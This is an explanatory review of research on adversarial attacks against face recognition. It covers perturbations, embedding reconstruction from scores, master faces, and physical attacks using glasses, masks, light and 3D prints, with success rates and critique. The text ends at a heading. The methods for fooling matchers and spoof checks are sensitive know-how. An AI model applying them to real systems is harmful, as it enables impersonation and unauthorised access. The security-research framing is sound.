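*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at the 2025 International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB) that tested whether attacks transfer to systems whose builders expected them. The organizers gave the teams training data from CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs, and Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test set. They then attacked the submitted systems using a private set of good-quality photographs similar to those in visa applications. From the set's 11,000 same-person pairs and 100,000 different-person pairs, they made 44,000 dodging attacks and 220,000 impersonation attacks. For the gradient attacks, they used a public ArcFace model as the surrogate.

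The table shows attack success rates for three of the four systems, two of which came from the same team. The last row gives each system's equal error rate on unaltered photographs, meaning its error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common.

| Attack | Team-Roma | Gradient Ascent-0 | Gradient Ascent-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging: grid of black lines | 71.1% | 73.2% | 73.0% |
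| Dodging: altered leading bits of pixel values | 81.8% | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| Dodging: gradient noise in patches (PI-FGSM) | 40.6% | 27.6% | 30.5% |
| Dodging: gradients from scaled copies (SI-FGSM) | 14.0% | 20.8% | 21.9% |
| Impersonation: PI-FGSM | 19.8% | 13.9% | 14.1% |
| Impersonation: SI-FGSM | 6.1% | 10.9% | 11.2% |
| Equal error rate without an attack | 4.1% | 12.9% | 13.1% |

The two most effective attacks cause obvious damage to the picture, so they are weak evidence about barely visible changes. With gradient noise, dodging succeeded about twice as often as impersonation. Impersonation may have been even less effective against the two Gradient Ascent systems than the table suggests, because its success rates there are close to the equal error rates. At a similar threshold, many of those successes would be false matches that needed no attack. False matches don't explain PI-FGSM's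 19.8% success rate against Team-Roma's system, which is almost five times that system's equal error rate. The competition ranked systems on a combination of success rate and equal error rate instead of fixing a strict false match rate. The fourth system had an equal error rate of 39% before any attack, which makes its results hard to interpret.

AdvFaceGAN achieved much higher rates against systems without a special defence. Huang et al. trained a generator on 455,594 photographs of 10,575 people. The generator takes a photograph of the attacker and one of the victim, and outputs a pattern to add to the attacker's photograph. A second network learns to tell altered faces from real ones, which pushes the generator to make the results look natural. Several surrogate models measure how similar the altered face is to the victim and, with a smaller weight, to the attacker, because Huang et al.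 wanted a picture that matched both people. Once the generator is trained, the attacker can produce a new picture in one pass without computing gradients. Kilany and Mahfouz call this a semi-white-box attack, because the attacker needs a model's weights only while training the generator.

The main test paired 10 attackers with 100 victims from LFW. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, the final version succeeded 99.2% of the time against MobileFace, 94.4% against CosFace and 83.5% against SphereFace. The surrogates and these targets came from the same public library, and some used the same loss functions, which probably made transfer easier.

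The tests on commercial services are stronger evidence. The next table gives the share of altered photographs that three face comparison services accepted as the victim, with the share that also still matched the attacker in brackets. The thresholds were meant to give a false match rate of one in 10,000, the limit NIST sets.

| Attack | Aliyun | Tencent | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5.0% (5.0%) | 21.1% (21.1%) | 27.4% (27.4%) |
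| MIM | 36.7% (34.3%) | 51.2% (50.1%) | 67.2% (65.2%) |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0% (0%) | 1.7% (1.7%) | 2.7% (2.7%) |
| Sibling-Attack | 82.0% (16.5%) | 85.2% (39.5%) | 92.0% (51.5%) |
| AdvFaceGAN | 79.3% (62.1%) | 76.5% (58.4%) | 89.8% (68.3%) |

Sibling-Attack, which also uses gradients from a model that recognises facial attributes, was slightly better at plain impersonation but left far more visible damage. AdvFaceGAN was best at producing pictures that matched both people. The comparison favours AdvFaceGAN over the first three methods, which used ArcFace as their only surrogate. Even so, in two of three cases a commercial service accepted about half or more of the pictures made with MIM, an old method. Every successful FGSM picture still matched the attacker, so impersonation can succeed without dodging.

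The 2026 attacks have high average success rates, but they were tested under easier conditions. *Adv-TGD*, an earlier attack by Ahmadieh and Karimian, reaches an average impersonation success rate of 85.9%, and *DiffAttack* reaches 84.9%. Both adjust a small add-on to the image generator Stable Diffusion for each pair of faces, using three surrogates and keeping a fourth model as the unseen target. The tests used 1,000 pairs from each of two high-quality portrait sets, CelebA-HQ and FFHQ, with five victims per set and a nominal false match rate of 1%. That rate is ten times the one in Huang et al.'s main test, so the results aren't clearly stronger than AdvFaceGAN's.

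The actual false match rate may have been higher still. Unaltered photographs passed as the victim 4.3% of the time on average. That would fit Parlayıcı and colleagues' finding that commonly used thresholds are too low, although five victims per set is a small sample. The averages also hide weaker results against FaceNet, where *Adv-TGD* succeeded in 63.4% of cases and *DiffAttack* in 62.6%. Each paper lists the same FaceNet rate for both sets of portraits, an unlikely coincidence that calls for some caution.

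The changes would also exceed a limit of 8 levels per colour value. The average PSNR is 28.2 decibels for *Adv-TGD* and 24.5 for *DiffAttack*, which corresponds to typical changes of about 10 and 15 brightness levels. The results still look natural because the generator changes the face coherently.

### When can an attacker control the pixels?

All these attacks require control over the digital image that reaches the system. *StyleAT* describes this as realistic when images come from devices the operator doesn't control, such as uploads to social media or photographs submitted to open an account online. In Huang et al.'s scenario, an employee submits an altered photograph for a workplace attendance system. An administrator looks at the photograph and enrols it, so it never passes through the spoof check at the camera.

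An attacker who controls the uploaded file doesn't fully control the feature extractor's input, because the service may compress or resize the picture and its detector chooses the crop. The white-box calculation at the start of this explanation left out these steps, and Croft and colleagues' results suggest that an unfamiliar crop alone can make many attempts fail. The problem is particularly hard for people who alter photographs before posting them, because they can't know which systems will later process the pictures and can't change the pattern in copies others have made.

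An impersonator usually has an easier task in this respect, because they attack one known service and can often prepare the picture in advance. They still need a photograph of the victim and a way to submit a file. If the operator takes the picture with its own camera, the attacker cannot set individual colour values and has to change what is in front of the camera, for example with a printed pattern.

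## What can an attacker do with only scores or a few login attempts?

Each time someone submits a face, a face comparison service returns a score to the business that uses it, and a login screen at least shows whether it accepted the face. An attacker can exploit either response without the model's weights or a photograph of the victim. The attacker's success depends on how much each response reveals and how many responses they can collect.

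### How scores locate an unknown face

In older score-based attacks, the attacker submits a face, changes it slightly and keeps the changes that raise the score. Kim and colleagues list such attacks that used between 4,000 and 50,000 queries per victim, and they note that the gradually adjusted faces often leave a pattern that operators can detect. Their own attack, from August 2026, uses 100 faces chosen in advance and treats each score as a measurement.

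Anna's stored embedding in the earlier example was (0.6, 0.8). Suppose that an attacker who doesn't know this submits two faces with the known embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). The similarities are 0.6 and 0.8, which are exactly the two numbers the attacker was missing. When embeddings have length 1, every similarity score is the dot product of a known embedding xᵢ and the unknown one y:

sᵢ = xᵢ · y

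Each score therefore gives one linear equation for the numbers in y. With 512 unknown numbers, 512 exact scores from different enough faces would determine the embedding.

A hundred scores leave much of the embedding undetermined. Suppose that Anna's embedding has three numbers, (0.60, 0.64, 0.48), and that the attacker has tested only the first two directions. The natural estimate sets the third number to zero, giving (0.60, 0.64, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.88 to the real embedding. In general, this similarity equals the length of the part of the embedding that lies in the tested directions. For 100 random directions out of 512, that is about √(100/512), or 0.44. For the ArcFace model that Kim and colleagues used as their surrogate, the threshold is about 0.25 at a false match rate of one in 10,000 and 0.54 at one in a million. A rough estimate can therefore pass at the lower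 threshold, but the attacker needs a much more precise one to pass at the higher threshold.

The missing directions are one of three sources of error that Kim and colleagues identify. Another is that the attacker knows the embeddings of the submitted faces only in the surrogate model, while the scores come from the target. The method still works because well-trained models arrange faces in roughly the same way, so two faces are about as similar in one model as in another. A commercial confidence score also has to be converted into a similarity first, using an estimated formula. The third source of error is the network that turns the estimated embedding back into a picture, because the picture's embedding never quite equals the intended one.

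Kim and colleagues measured these errors by removing them one at a time from an earlier 100-query attack. With all three present, the average similarity between the reconstructed face and the victim was 0.33, and only about 0.2% of the faces passed at a false match rate of one in a million. Attacking the surrogate itself, which removes the mismatch between models, raised the average to 0.46. Assuming a perfect reconstruction network raised it to 0.53. Choosing better directions raised it to 0.64, and more than 97% of the faces then passed.

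### Results at strict thresholds

The improved attack reduces all three errors. It uses faces that lie along the directions in which the embeddings of a large public collection vary most, a correction for differences between the two models, and a more accurate reconstruction network. Against Amazon's Rekognition at a threshold of 99, the better choice of faces alone raised the success rate on photographs from LFW from 0.33% to 46.7%. Adding the correction raised it to 56.1%, and adding the new network raised it to 92.8%. The full attack had slightly higher success rates on two harder sets of photographs, at 95.2% on CFP-FP, which mixes front and side views, and 96.9% on AgeDB, which shows people at different ages.

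Success rates varied more against open models with thresholds set to a false match rate of one in a million. On LFW, the lowest rate was 32.63%, against ViT-KPRPE, which differs from the surrogate in architecture, training data and loss function. The highest was 89.27%, against TopoFR, which shares the surrogate's architecture. The next table compares these rates with the share of genuine pairs that each model accepted at the same threshold.

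| Photographs | ViT-KPRPE: attack | ViT-KPRPE: genuine pairs | TopoFR: attack | TopoFR: genuine pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 32.6% | 95.4% | 89.3% | 97.2% |
| CFP-FP | 37.2% | 53.1% | 93.1% | 60.1% |
| AgeDB | 50.3% | 32.0% | 93.5% | 58.6% |

On AgeDB, both models accepted the reconstructed faces more often than real photographs of the right person. This is possible because the attack reconstructs the embedding of one stored picture, while a real photograph may show the person years older or with their head turned.

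The low acceptance of genuine pairs also suggests that these thresholds are stricter than intended. Kim and colleagues set them by comparing photographs of 4,096 people from CASIA-WebFace, a collection gathered from the web. This gives about 8.4 million pairs, so the threshold for falsely accepting one pair in a million depends on the eight or so most similar pairs. If a few of those pairs showed one person listed under two names, that would be enough to raise the threshold. For ViT-KPRPE, the threshold rises by only about 0.05 with each tenfold reduction in the false acceptance rate, reaching 0.30 at one in 100,000. It then jumps to 0.52 at one in a million. At one in 100,000, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time against both models in the table, so the success rates at one in a million may understate the danger.

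The 100 queries include only comparisons with the victim's stored face. The correction also requires the target system's scores for every pair of the attacker's own 100 faces, which takes another 4,950 comparisons. The attacker can collect these scores once, in advance, and reuse them for every victim, so a limit on attempts per account wouldn't affect them. The correction matters less than the other two improvements. It helped against Amazon but made little difference against the open models.

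In all these tests, Kim and colleagues submitted the reconstructed faces to Amazon's comparison service as image files, with no camera or spoof check. Amazon's detector found a face in every picture, though the pictures were only 128 by 128 pixels. The faces barely resemble the victims to a human viewer, so an employee who compared the two photographs would probably notice the difference. Using a different network that produces sharper faces of 512 by 512 pixels reduced the success rate at a threshold of 99 to 53.9%.

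The attack also needs scores, which a business can keep private. If a login page shows only "accepted" or "rejected", an ordinary user can't collect the scores. Kim and colleagues consider this only a partial remedy because developers and other insiders may still see the raw scores.

They also tested two changes to the model itself. Training that spreads embeddings more evenly, so that 100 directions capture less of each face, reduced the success rate on LFW to 41.3% at a false match rate of one in a million. A model designed to arrange faces differently from public models reduced it to 0.13%. These tests did not change the surrogate, though, and an attacker whose surrogate was trained in the same way as the modified model might succeed more often.

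### The chance of getting in without trying

An attacker who sees only acceptances and rejections can always submit photographs of random strangers. This is the zero-effort impostor that the false match rate describes, and it sets the baseline that any cleverer attack has to beat. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of Q faces passes is:

P = 1 − (1 − FMR)^Q

At a false match rate of one in 10,000, an attacker with 30 tries succeeds about 0.3% of the time, and one with five tries about 0.05%. At one in a million, an attacker with 30 tries succeeds about 0.003% of the time. Submitting 30 photographs of the same stranger would help much less than these figures suggest, because if one photograph fails, the others probably will too.

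Measurements agree well with the formula. In *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, 30 random faces matched 0.29% of the faces in LFW and 0.33% of those in CASIA-WebFace when Amazon's service compared them at a false match rate of one in 10,000. A low success rate per account offers less protection if the attacker doesn't care whose account they enter. At 0.3%, someone who could make 30 tries on each of 1,000 accounts would expect to get into about three.

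### The rise and fall of master faces

A master face would improve on these odds by matching many people at once. Such a face is geometrically possible even if the people look nothing alike. If two people's embeddings are at right angles, their similarity is 0, but a point halfway between them has a similarity of 0.71 to each. For m people whose embeddings are all at right angles to each other, the central point has a similarity of 1/√m to each. One embedding could therefore match about 15 such people at a threshold of 0.25, but only three at 0.54. To match a substantial part of the population, an attacker has to find places where embeddings cluster and a picture whose embedding falls there.

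Nguyen, Yamagishi and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks*, made the first master faces, which each match many enrolled people. Biometrics researchers call any sample that does this a "wolf", and had earlier made wolves for fingerprint readers. The method generates 22 faces with StyleGAN, measures their average similarity to everyone in a database, and uses the results to choose the next 22. After 1,000 rounds, which took less than a day on an ordinary computer, the best face matched up to 35% of the people in LFW.

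But the threshold was lenient enough for strangers to match about 2% to 3% of the time, and the face was tested on the same recognition model it was made for. When two master faces were tried on three other models with two databases, only one of the 12 combinations worked, and its model had been trained partly on the same photographs as the original target.

*Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf, 2021) describes a search that finds one master face, removes everyone it matches, and then looks for another face to cover the people who remain. Nine faces together matched 44% of the 5,749 people in LFW for FaceNet and SphereFace, at a false match rate of about one in 1,000, and 64% for Dlib, an older model, at its recommended threshold. Nine random faces would match about 0.9% at a rate of one in 1,000. The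 paper concludes that face authentication is "extremely vulnerable".

The nine faces were optimised for the same people and models used in the test, which accounts for some of that success. In a fairer test, the search for a single face used one group of people and the evaluation used another. The best faces from the new search method still matched between 17% and 22% of the second group. Shmelkin and colleagues did not claim that the attack would also work on new models. A longer version, *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022), extended the experiments to six models for photographs and two for 3D scans. One 3D master face matched more than 32% of the people in its test set.

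Master faces were much less successful against unfamiliar models. Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (2021), in *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, tested them on five models and counted an attack as successful if the face matched more often than ordinary strangers did, by any margin. Faces made with a single model and database met this lenient standard in 9 of 12 cases when the attacker knew the architecture, the training data and the database of faces, but in only 1 of 48 when all three were unfamiliar.

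Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless described every system as vulnerable. That conclusion is hard to apply to secure systems because, at the settings they used, the ArcFace model accepted 12% to 14% of ordinary strangers from LFW. Master faces could generally still match when printed on paper or shown on a laptop, but these systems had no spoof check.

*On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct challenge. It compared the master faces printed in the earlier papers with three large collections of photographs, using six newer models that included ArcFace and MagFace. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, the master faces matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people on average. A random face would match around 0.1%, or somewhat more where a person has several photographs and only one has to match. The master faces did no better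 on LFW, even though the search that produced them had used much of that dataset.

Terhörst and colleagues also argued theoretically that, if a model separated everyone perfectly, a master face would be useful only with fewer than about ten dimensions. The number of distinguishable people would grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, while the number that one face could match would grow only polynomially. They calculated this for three to ten dimensions and extrapolated to 512, so the exact figures are uncertain. More importantly, real models don't separate everyone perfectly, and master faces depend on that imperfection.

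The experiments show that old master faces fail on newer models, but they don't show what would happen if someone searched for master faces on a newer model directly. Terhörst and colleagues suggest that a model may be vulnerable to faces made specifically for it. The practical question was how an attacker could make such faces without access to the target model.

### Studying the service the target uses

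*Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, presented at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) in November 2026, describes an attacker who becomes a customer of the same face recognition company as the target business. Many businesses pay a company such as Amazon or Tencent for face recognition instead of building their own, and it is often public knowledge which one they use. As a customer, the attacker can't access the business's enrolled users but can compare photographs they choose and see the scores.

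An attacker can use the scores to reconstruct how the service arranges face embeddings, just as someone can redraw a map from the distances between cities without knowing which way is north. The result is a rotated copy of the actual embeddings. It works just as well as the originals for finding regions where many faces lie close together, because rotation doesn't change the distances between them.

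The next step is a coverage problem. Given the embeddings of many people, the attacker wants the Q points that together match as many of them as possible. The Q points that match the most people individually may not be the best set, because they may match many of the same people. Suppose one point matches people 1 to 5, another matches people 3 to 6, and a third matches people 7 to 9. The first two points together match six people, while the first and third match eight. Finding the best set is computationally hard in general, but repeatedly choosing the point that adds the most new people is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best coverage available from the same candidates.

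Earlier searches looked for master faces among the pictures a generator could produce. The 2026 attack first finds the best points among the embeddings, then reconstructs a face for each from scores, using the earlier 100-query method that Kim and colleagues later improved. A point that matches many people may not produce a usable picture. Shmelkin and colleagues had found nine points that together matched 92% of the people in LFW for Dlib, but when they turned the points into pictures, Dlib's detector found a face in only two, and no picture matched more than about 2% of people.

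The largest gain was against ElasticFace, an open model. With five tries at a false match rate of one in 100,000, the master faces matched 0.076% of faces in LFW, or 9.5 times as many as random faces. The gains against Amazon's service were smaller:

| Tries and false match rate | LFW: random faces | LFW: master faces | CASIA-WebFace: random faces | CASIA-WebFace: master faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
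| 5 tries, one in 10,000 | 0.049% | 0.143% | 0.055% | 0.158% |
| 30 tries, one in 10,000 | 0.294% | 0.817% | 0.332% | 1.039% |
| 5 tries, one in 100,000 | 0.007% | 0.046% | 0.008% | 0.014% |
| 30 tries, one in 100,000 | 0.041% | 0.114% | 0.045% | 0.153% |

The results for 30 tries at one in 10,000 are the most reliable, and there the master faces did about three times as well as random ones. The extreme ratios come from very few matches, since LFW contains 13,233 photographs and 0.076% of them is at most ten. Against Amazon with five tries at one in 100,000, the improvement was 6.57 times on LFW but only 1.75 times on CASIA-WebFace.

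Amazon customers who keep the default confidence threshold of 80 should see fewer successful attacks than the table shows, because this study used lower thresholds. A false match rate of one in 10,000 corresponded to a confidence score of about 45, and one in 100,000 to about 69.

Part of the improvement came from the better search rather than from studying the service. Master faces made entirely on a surrogate ArcFace model matched 0.47% of LFW and 0.57% of CASIA-WebFace when tested on Amazon with 30 tries at a false match rate of one in 10,000. These rates are well above the baseline, so modern models share some crowded regions. Studying the service nearly doubled the rates, for about $100 in fees. With only five tries, however, the surrogate's faces did slightly better on CASIA-WebFace than those made for Amazon.

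Most of the master faces made for Amazon look like white men, but they also matched women and people of other ethnicities. As with Kim and colleagues' reconstructions, faces that the model rates as similar may not look similar to a person. The tests again used image files, so an attacker at a real login would also have to get past the camera and any spoof check.

When a system searches a gallery, even a small chance of matching each person can give an attacker a large chance of matching someone. If the master faces have a chance ρ of matching any one person, and N people are enrolled independently, the chance of matching at least one is 1 − (1 − ρ)^N. At Amazon's rates on LFW for 30 tries, with a false match rate of one in 10,000, an attacker at a door that admits any of 100 employees would get in about 56% of the time with master faces and 26% with random ones. The 26% figure shows that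 the lenient threshold is a serious weakness here even without master faces.

Hiding scores from people who log in doesn't stop this method, since the attacker gets the scores as a paying customer of the company behind the system. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* suggests adding random noise to the scores, which would make the attacker's map less accurate, but it doesn't test how much noise would be needed or how much it would inconvenience honest customers.

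### Matching some people while avoiding others

An attacker may want to match only certain people. In a DodgePersonation attack, a single image has to match everyone in one set, A, and nobody in another, B:

- s(x′, a) ≥ τ for every person a in A
- s(x′, b) < τ for every person b in B

Here s is the similarity and τ is the threshold. Someone on a watchlist might put a building's employees in A, to match them, and their own watchlist photograph in B, to avoid matching it. Ordinary impersonation has one person in A and nobody in B, dodging has nobody in A, and an ideal master face would have everyone in A. This attack also differs from a backdoor that makes one face match everyone, because the attacker changes only the image and not the model.

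A three-dimensional example shows how both conditions can hold. Suppose the threshold is 0.40, the two people to match have the embeddings (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the person to avoid has (0.6, 0, 0.8). The point halfway between the first two, (0.71, 0.71, 0), has a similarity of 0.42 to the third, which is above the threshold. Moving the point slightly away from the third, to (0.70, 0.70, −0.14), reduces that similarity to 0.31 and lowers the similarity to each of the first two only from 0.71 to 0.70. With 512 dimensions there is much more room for such adjustments. The task becomes harder as A grows, because the similarity to each person in A falls closer to the threshold, and it can become impossible if someone in B closely resembles someone in A.

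The earlier tests on commercial services include the simplest case, with the victim in A and the attacker in B. On Aliyun, 65.5% of the Sibling-Attack pictures matched the victim but not the attacker.

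## Do the attacks work in front of a real camera?

The reconstructed faces and master faces described so far reached the recognition services as image files. At a door, a border gate or a phone, the system takes its own picture, so an attacker can change only what is in front of the camera. Researchers have tried glasses, hats, makeup, projected light, phone screens and sheets of glass. Some of these attacks worked nearly every time in a controlled room, against a model whose weights the attacker knew. Success rates fell, often steeply, when researchers moved from simulated paint to real paint or from academic spoof checks to commercial ones.

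### From the printer to the model

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) showed why faint pixel changes don't survive outside the computer. Their white-box attack on a whole digital face changed each pixel by 1.7 on average. Printing a pattern and scanning it back in introduced an average error of 22.9, more than 13 times as much.

Physical attacks therefore make a strong change to a small area. Wang and colleagues write the altered image as:

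x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · p

Here x is the ordinary image, p is the pattern, and M is a mask that equals 1 where the pattern covers the image and 0 elsewhere. A limit on the area the pattern covers replaces the limit ε on each colour value.

The pattern goes through several stages that the attacker doesn't control. A printer can reproduce only some colours and distorts others. The wearer's head turns, the light changes, and the camera adds noise, adjusts the colours and compresses the picture. *Face De-Identification* reports that patterns designed without a model of this camera processing lose much of their effect. The detector also has to find the face, unless the attacker's goal is to hide it. If the system has a spoof check, the image has to both pass as a live person and produce the right similarity.

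Cohen and Sharif (2023) note in *Accessorize in the Dark* that near-infrared cameras, which don't record ordinary colour, are widely used for access control and were thought to be harder to fool because their images vary less. Earlier attacks had targeted colour images, so Cohen and Sharif designed new ones for near-infrared. Two inks that contrast strongly in daylight may look much the same to a near-infrared camera, so a successful test with an ordinary camera doesn't show that the same object would work on a near-infrared one.

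### Designing a pattern for many pictures at once

The standard answer to changing conditions is expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker looks for a pattern that works on average over many random variations of the picture. For impersonation, the problem is:

find the p that maximises E[s(t(x′))], with t drawn at random from T

T is a collection of transformations, such as rotations, shifts, blurring and changes in brightness, and t is one of them. s is still the similarity to the victim's reference image. E is the average over all the random draws, which the attacker estimates from a limited sample. A dodger minimises the same quantity.

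Suppose the threshold is 0.40 and one pattern scores 0.90 when the wearer faces the camera but 0.10 when they turn slightly. A second pattern scores 0.55 and 0.50. An attacker who optimised only for the frontal picture would choose the first pattern, which fails when the wearer turns. EOT favours the second because its average is 0.525 rather than 0.50, and it passes both times. EOT can prepare a pattern only for conditions similar to those in T. If the attacker simulated small rotations and indoor light, the pattern may still fail at a steep camera angle or in direct sun.

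Sharif and colleagues used a simple version of this idea. They optimised one pattern over a whole set of photographs of the wearer, and at each step they shifted the glasses by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees. They also added two penalties, which gives this objective for impersonation:

minimise over p: Σ loss(x′) + 0.15 · TV(p) + 0.25 · NPS(p)

The sum runs over the photographs, and the loss is low when the classifier names the intended victim. TV, or total variation, adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels:

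TV(p) = Σ √((pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²)

A patch of solid colour has a total variation of zero, while a speckled one has a high value. Penalising total variation favours smooth patterns, which cameras capture more faithfully and people find less odd.

The non-printability score (NPS) keeps the pattern to colours the printer can produce. Sharif and colleagues printed a colour chart, photographed it and reduced the result to 30 representative colours. The score for a pixel is the product of its distances to all 30, so it is zero when the pixel matches one of them exactly and large when the pixel is far from all of them.

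A follow-up, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), replaced the small random shifts with measurements. The attacker wore 3D-printed frames marked with green dots so that the researchers could measure how the glasses moved with the head. The researchers also fitted equations to predict how each printed colour changes with the strength of the light.

### Eyeglass frames

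In the 2016 experiment, three of the researchers acted as the attackers. They printed the patterned frames on glossy paper, for about $0.22 a pair, and stuck them onto real glasses. Each stood at a fixed distance from a Canon T4i camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their head slightly. Each session produced 30 to 50 photographs.

The targets were two closed-set classifiers, one with 10 names and one with 143. Both had been trained to recognise the three attackers, and the attackers knew the models' weights. The photographs went straight to the classifiers, with no spoof check. The table shows the share of photographs in which each attack succeeded. The last column counts an impersonation only if the classifier's confidence in the victim's name exceeded a threshold of 0.85 for the smaller classifier or 0.90 for the larger one.

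| Classifier | Attacker | Dodging | Impersonation, no threshold | Impersonation, with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 names | A | 100% | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 names | B | 97.2% | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 names | C | 80.0% | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 names | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 names | B | 100% | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 names | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Sharif and colleagues paired attackers with victims at random, and success at impersonation depended heavily on the pairing. With the thresholds applied, two of the six attempts succeeded in every photograph and two failed in all of them.

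Attacker C achieved the 80% dodging rate against the smaller classifier only with larger frames, which covered 10% of the image instead of about 6%. With the normal frames, the classifier recognized C in every photograph. Of the ten people it was trained to recognize, only C wore glasses in the training photographs, so Sharif and colleagues suspected that the classifier had learned to associate glasses with C.

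The 2016 experiment compared the patterned frames with photographs taken without them, so part of its dodging success may have come from wearing glasses of any kind. The 2018 follow-up tested this on similar classifiers by adding glasses with harmless designs to digital photographs. These glasses caused a wrong name 7.8% of the time when the classifier had 10 names to choose from, and 26.9% when it had 143. After the researchers added pictures of people in glasses to the training data, the rate was at most 4.6%. This is less of a concern for the impersonation results, because harmless glasses produced a particular victim's name less than 1% of the time.

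The experiment showed that a white-box attack using a printed object can work in front of a real camera. The targets were closed-set classifiers, so it is weaker evidence about verification. Sharif and colleagues also attacked a commercial service, Face++, without knowing its weights, and all four impersonations they tried succeeded after an average of 25 to 134 queries. But the glasses in that attack were added only to the image files, as were the frames and masks in *FACESEC*.

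### Hats, masks, makeup, light and 3D prints

Later researchers tried to design attacks that covered more area, looked more natural or depended less on the target model's weights. *Face De-Identification* traces much of this history. AdvHat (2020) put a rectangular sticker on a hat. The sticker has more room for a pattern than a spectacle frame and leaves the face uncovered. During the COVID-19 pandemic, when covered faces became normal, Adversarial Mask printed a pattern on fabric face masks. It optimised one pattern for many wearers, so an attacker wouldn't need a new design for each face.

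Makeup is less conspicuous than either. AdvMakeup (2021) generates eye shadow that is meant to look natural while making the wearer match someone else. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later makeup attack, ImU. It uses gradients if the attacker knows the model and trial-and-error search if not. ImU needs photographs of both the attacker and the victim, and every user has to rerun the whole optimisation.

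An attacker can project light onto the face instead of putting an object on it. ALPA (2020) did this with an ordinary projector and a camera, calibrated to position the pattern and correct its colours. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) say in *Ghost Attack* that the method requires access to the model and a separate computation for each attack. ProjAttacker (2025) also simulates how skin reflects the projected light and how the camera processes the picture, but Borsukiewicz and colleagues point out that it still depends on controlled lighting.

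AT3D (2023), in which the attacker wears a 3D-printed surface on the face, achieved the best physical results against deployed products in this history. The method represents the surface with a standard 3D face model, which reduces a face to a short list of numbers. Optimising those numbers instead of every point on the surface made the attack transfer better to unseen systems. In physical tests it got past four commercial spoof-checking services, two phone systems and two access control systems. A spoof check can flag a flat sticker on a face, whereas a printed surface has the depth of a real face. However, the attacker needs a 3D printer, and the surface has to fit closely.

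### Four recent experiments

Since 2024, researchers have mostly sought cheaper attacks that need no knowledge of the target. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes AdvColor, an attack that shines coloured light on a printed photograph of the victim. Borsukiewicz and colleagues paint stripes or chevrons on the face to prevent a match. *From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiPA, in which a person holds a phone near their mouth with a pattern on its screen, also to prevent a match. Fitzsimmons and Czajka use a sheet of glass to reflect the victim's face over the attacker's.

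| Study | In front of the camera | Camera and distance | Threshold for a match | Spoof check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Printed photographs | iPhone 13, best at 60 cm | Set by a public matching model | One academic model; two commercial ones in a smaller test |
| Borsukiewicz and colleagues | 20 people with painted faces | Two distances, five poses | Tuned on unpainted photographs taken the same day | None |
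| Leonenkova and colleagues | 5 people holding a phone | Commercial face recognition camera | Unknown, set inside the camera | Unknown |
| Fitzsimmons and Czajka | 100 faces on a laptop screen | iPhone 15 Pro Max, within 91 cm | False match rates of 1% and 5% | Three models, tested separately from matching |

### Coloured light on a photograph

A good photograph of the victim already matches the victim, so AdvColor only has to get the photograph past the spoof check and an image quality check. Cao and colleagues describe the light by its red, green and blue values and search for a combination that makes the spoof check classify the photograph as live. The black-box search uses only the spoof check's yes-or-no output and a quality score for the picture.

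They first ran the search, which doesn't use gradients, on digital images. Without random transformations, it took 76 queries on average. With EOT, which applied random rotations, blur, glare and changes in brightness, it took 24,315, because each candidate colour had to work across 40 random variations.

They then lit real prints with the chosen colours, photographed them and passed the photographs to the models. Plain prints fooled the spoof check 7% of the time, and coloured light raised this to 96% under the best conditions. Cao and colleagues define the widely quoted 88% for the whole pipeline as the share matched to the right person among images that had already passed the spoof and quality checks. If 96% pass the spoof check and 88% of the remaining images match, the combined rate is about 84% at most, and lower if the quality check rejects any.

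The 96% also applies to one academic spoof check, trained and tested on recordings of the same 50 people. Against two commercial spoof checks, 500 photographs taken under coloured light succeeded 10.6% and 3.2% of the time. One reason for the low rates was that the commercial systems required the area around the face to be visible, which exposed the edges of the paper. One of the two also often rejected pictures taken in coloured light before checking for spoofs. The attack was at some disadvantage in this comparison because Cao and colleagues couldn't send enough queries to tune the light to these systems, so they used random colours. A real attacker might face the same limit. Colours tuned to one model also transferred poorly in simulation, where the best fooled a second academic model 31.6% of the time.

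Cao and colleagues argue that researchers have worried too much about whether people can see an attack. They surveyed 40 people who work in industry, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. After reading descriptions of several attacks, 78% judged attacks without a strict limit on pixel changes more harmful than faint pixel noise, and 98% judged them easier to carry out. Low equipment cost mattered to all the respondents, and half said customers had already reported problems with visible attacks.

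The argument is convincing for unattended doors, where nobody is there to notice a coloured lamp. The survey is weak evidence for it because it measured the opinions of a small, anonymous group. The descriptions they read also included each attack's reported performance, so AdvColor's high laboratory numbers may have influenced their ratings.

### Painted faces

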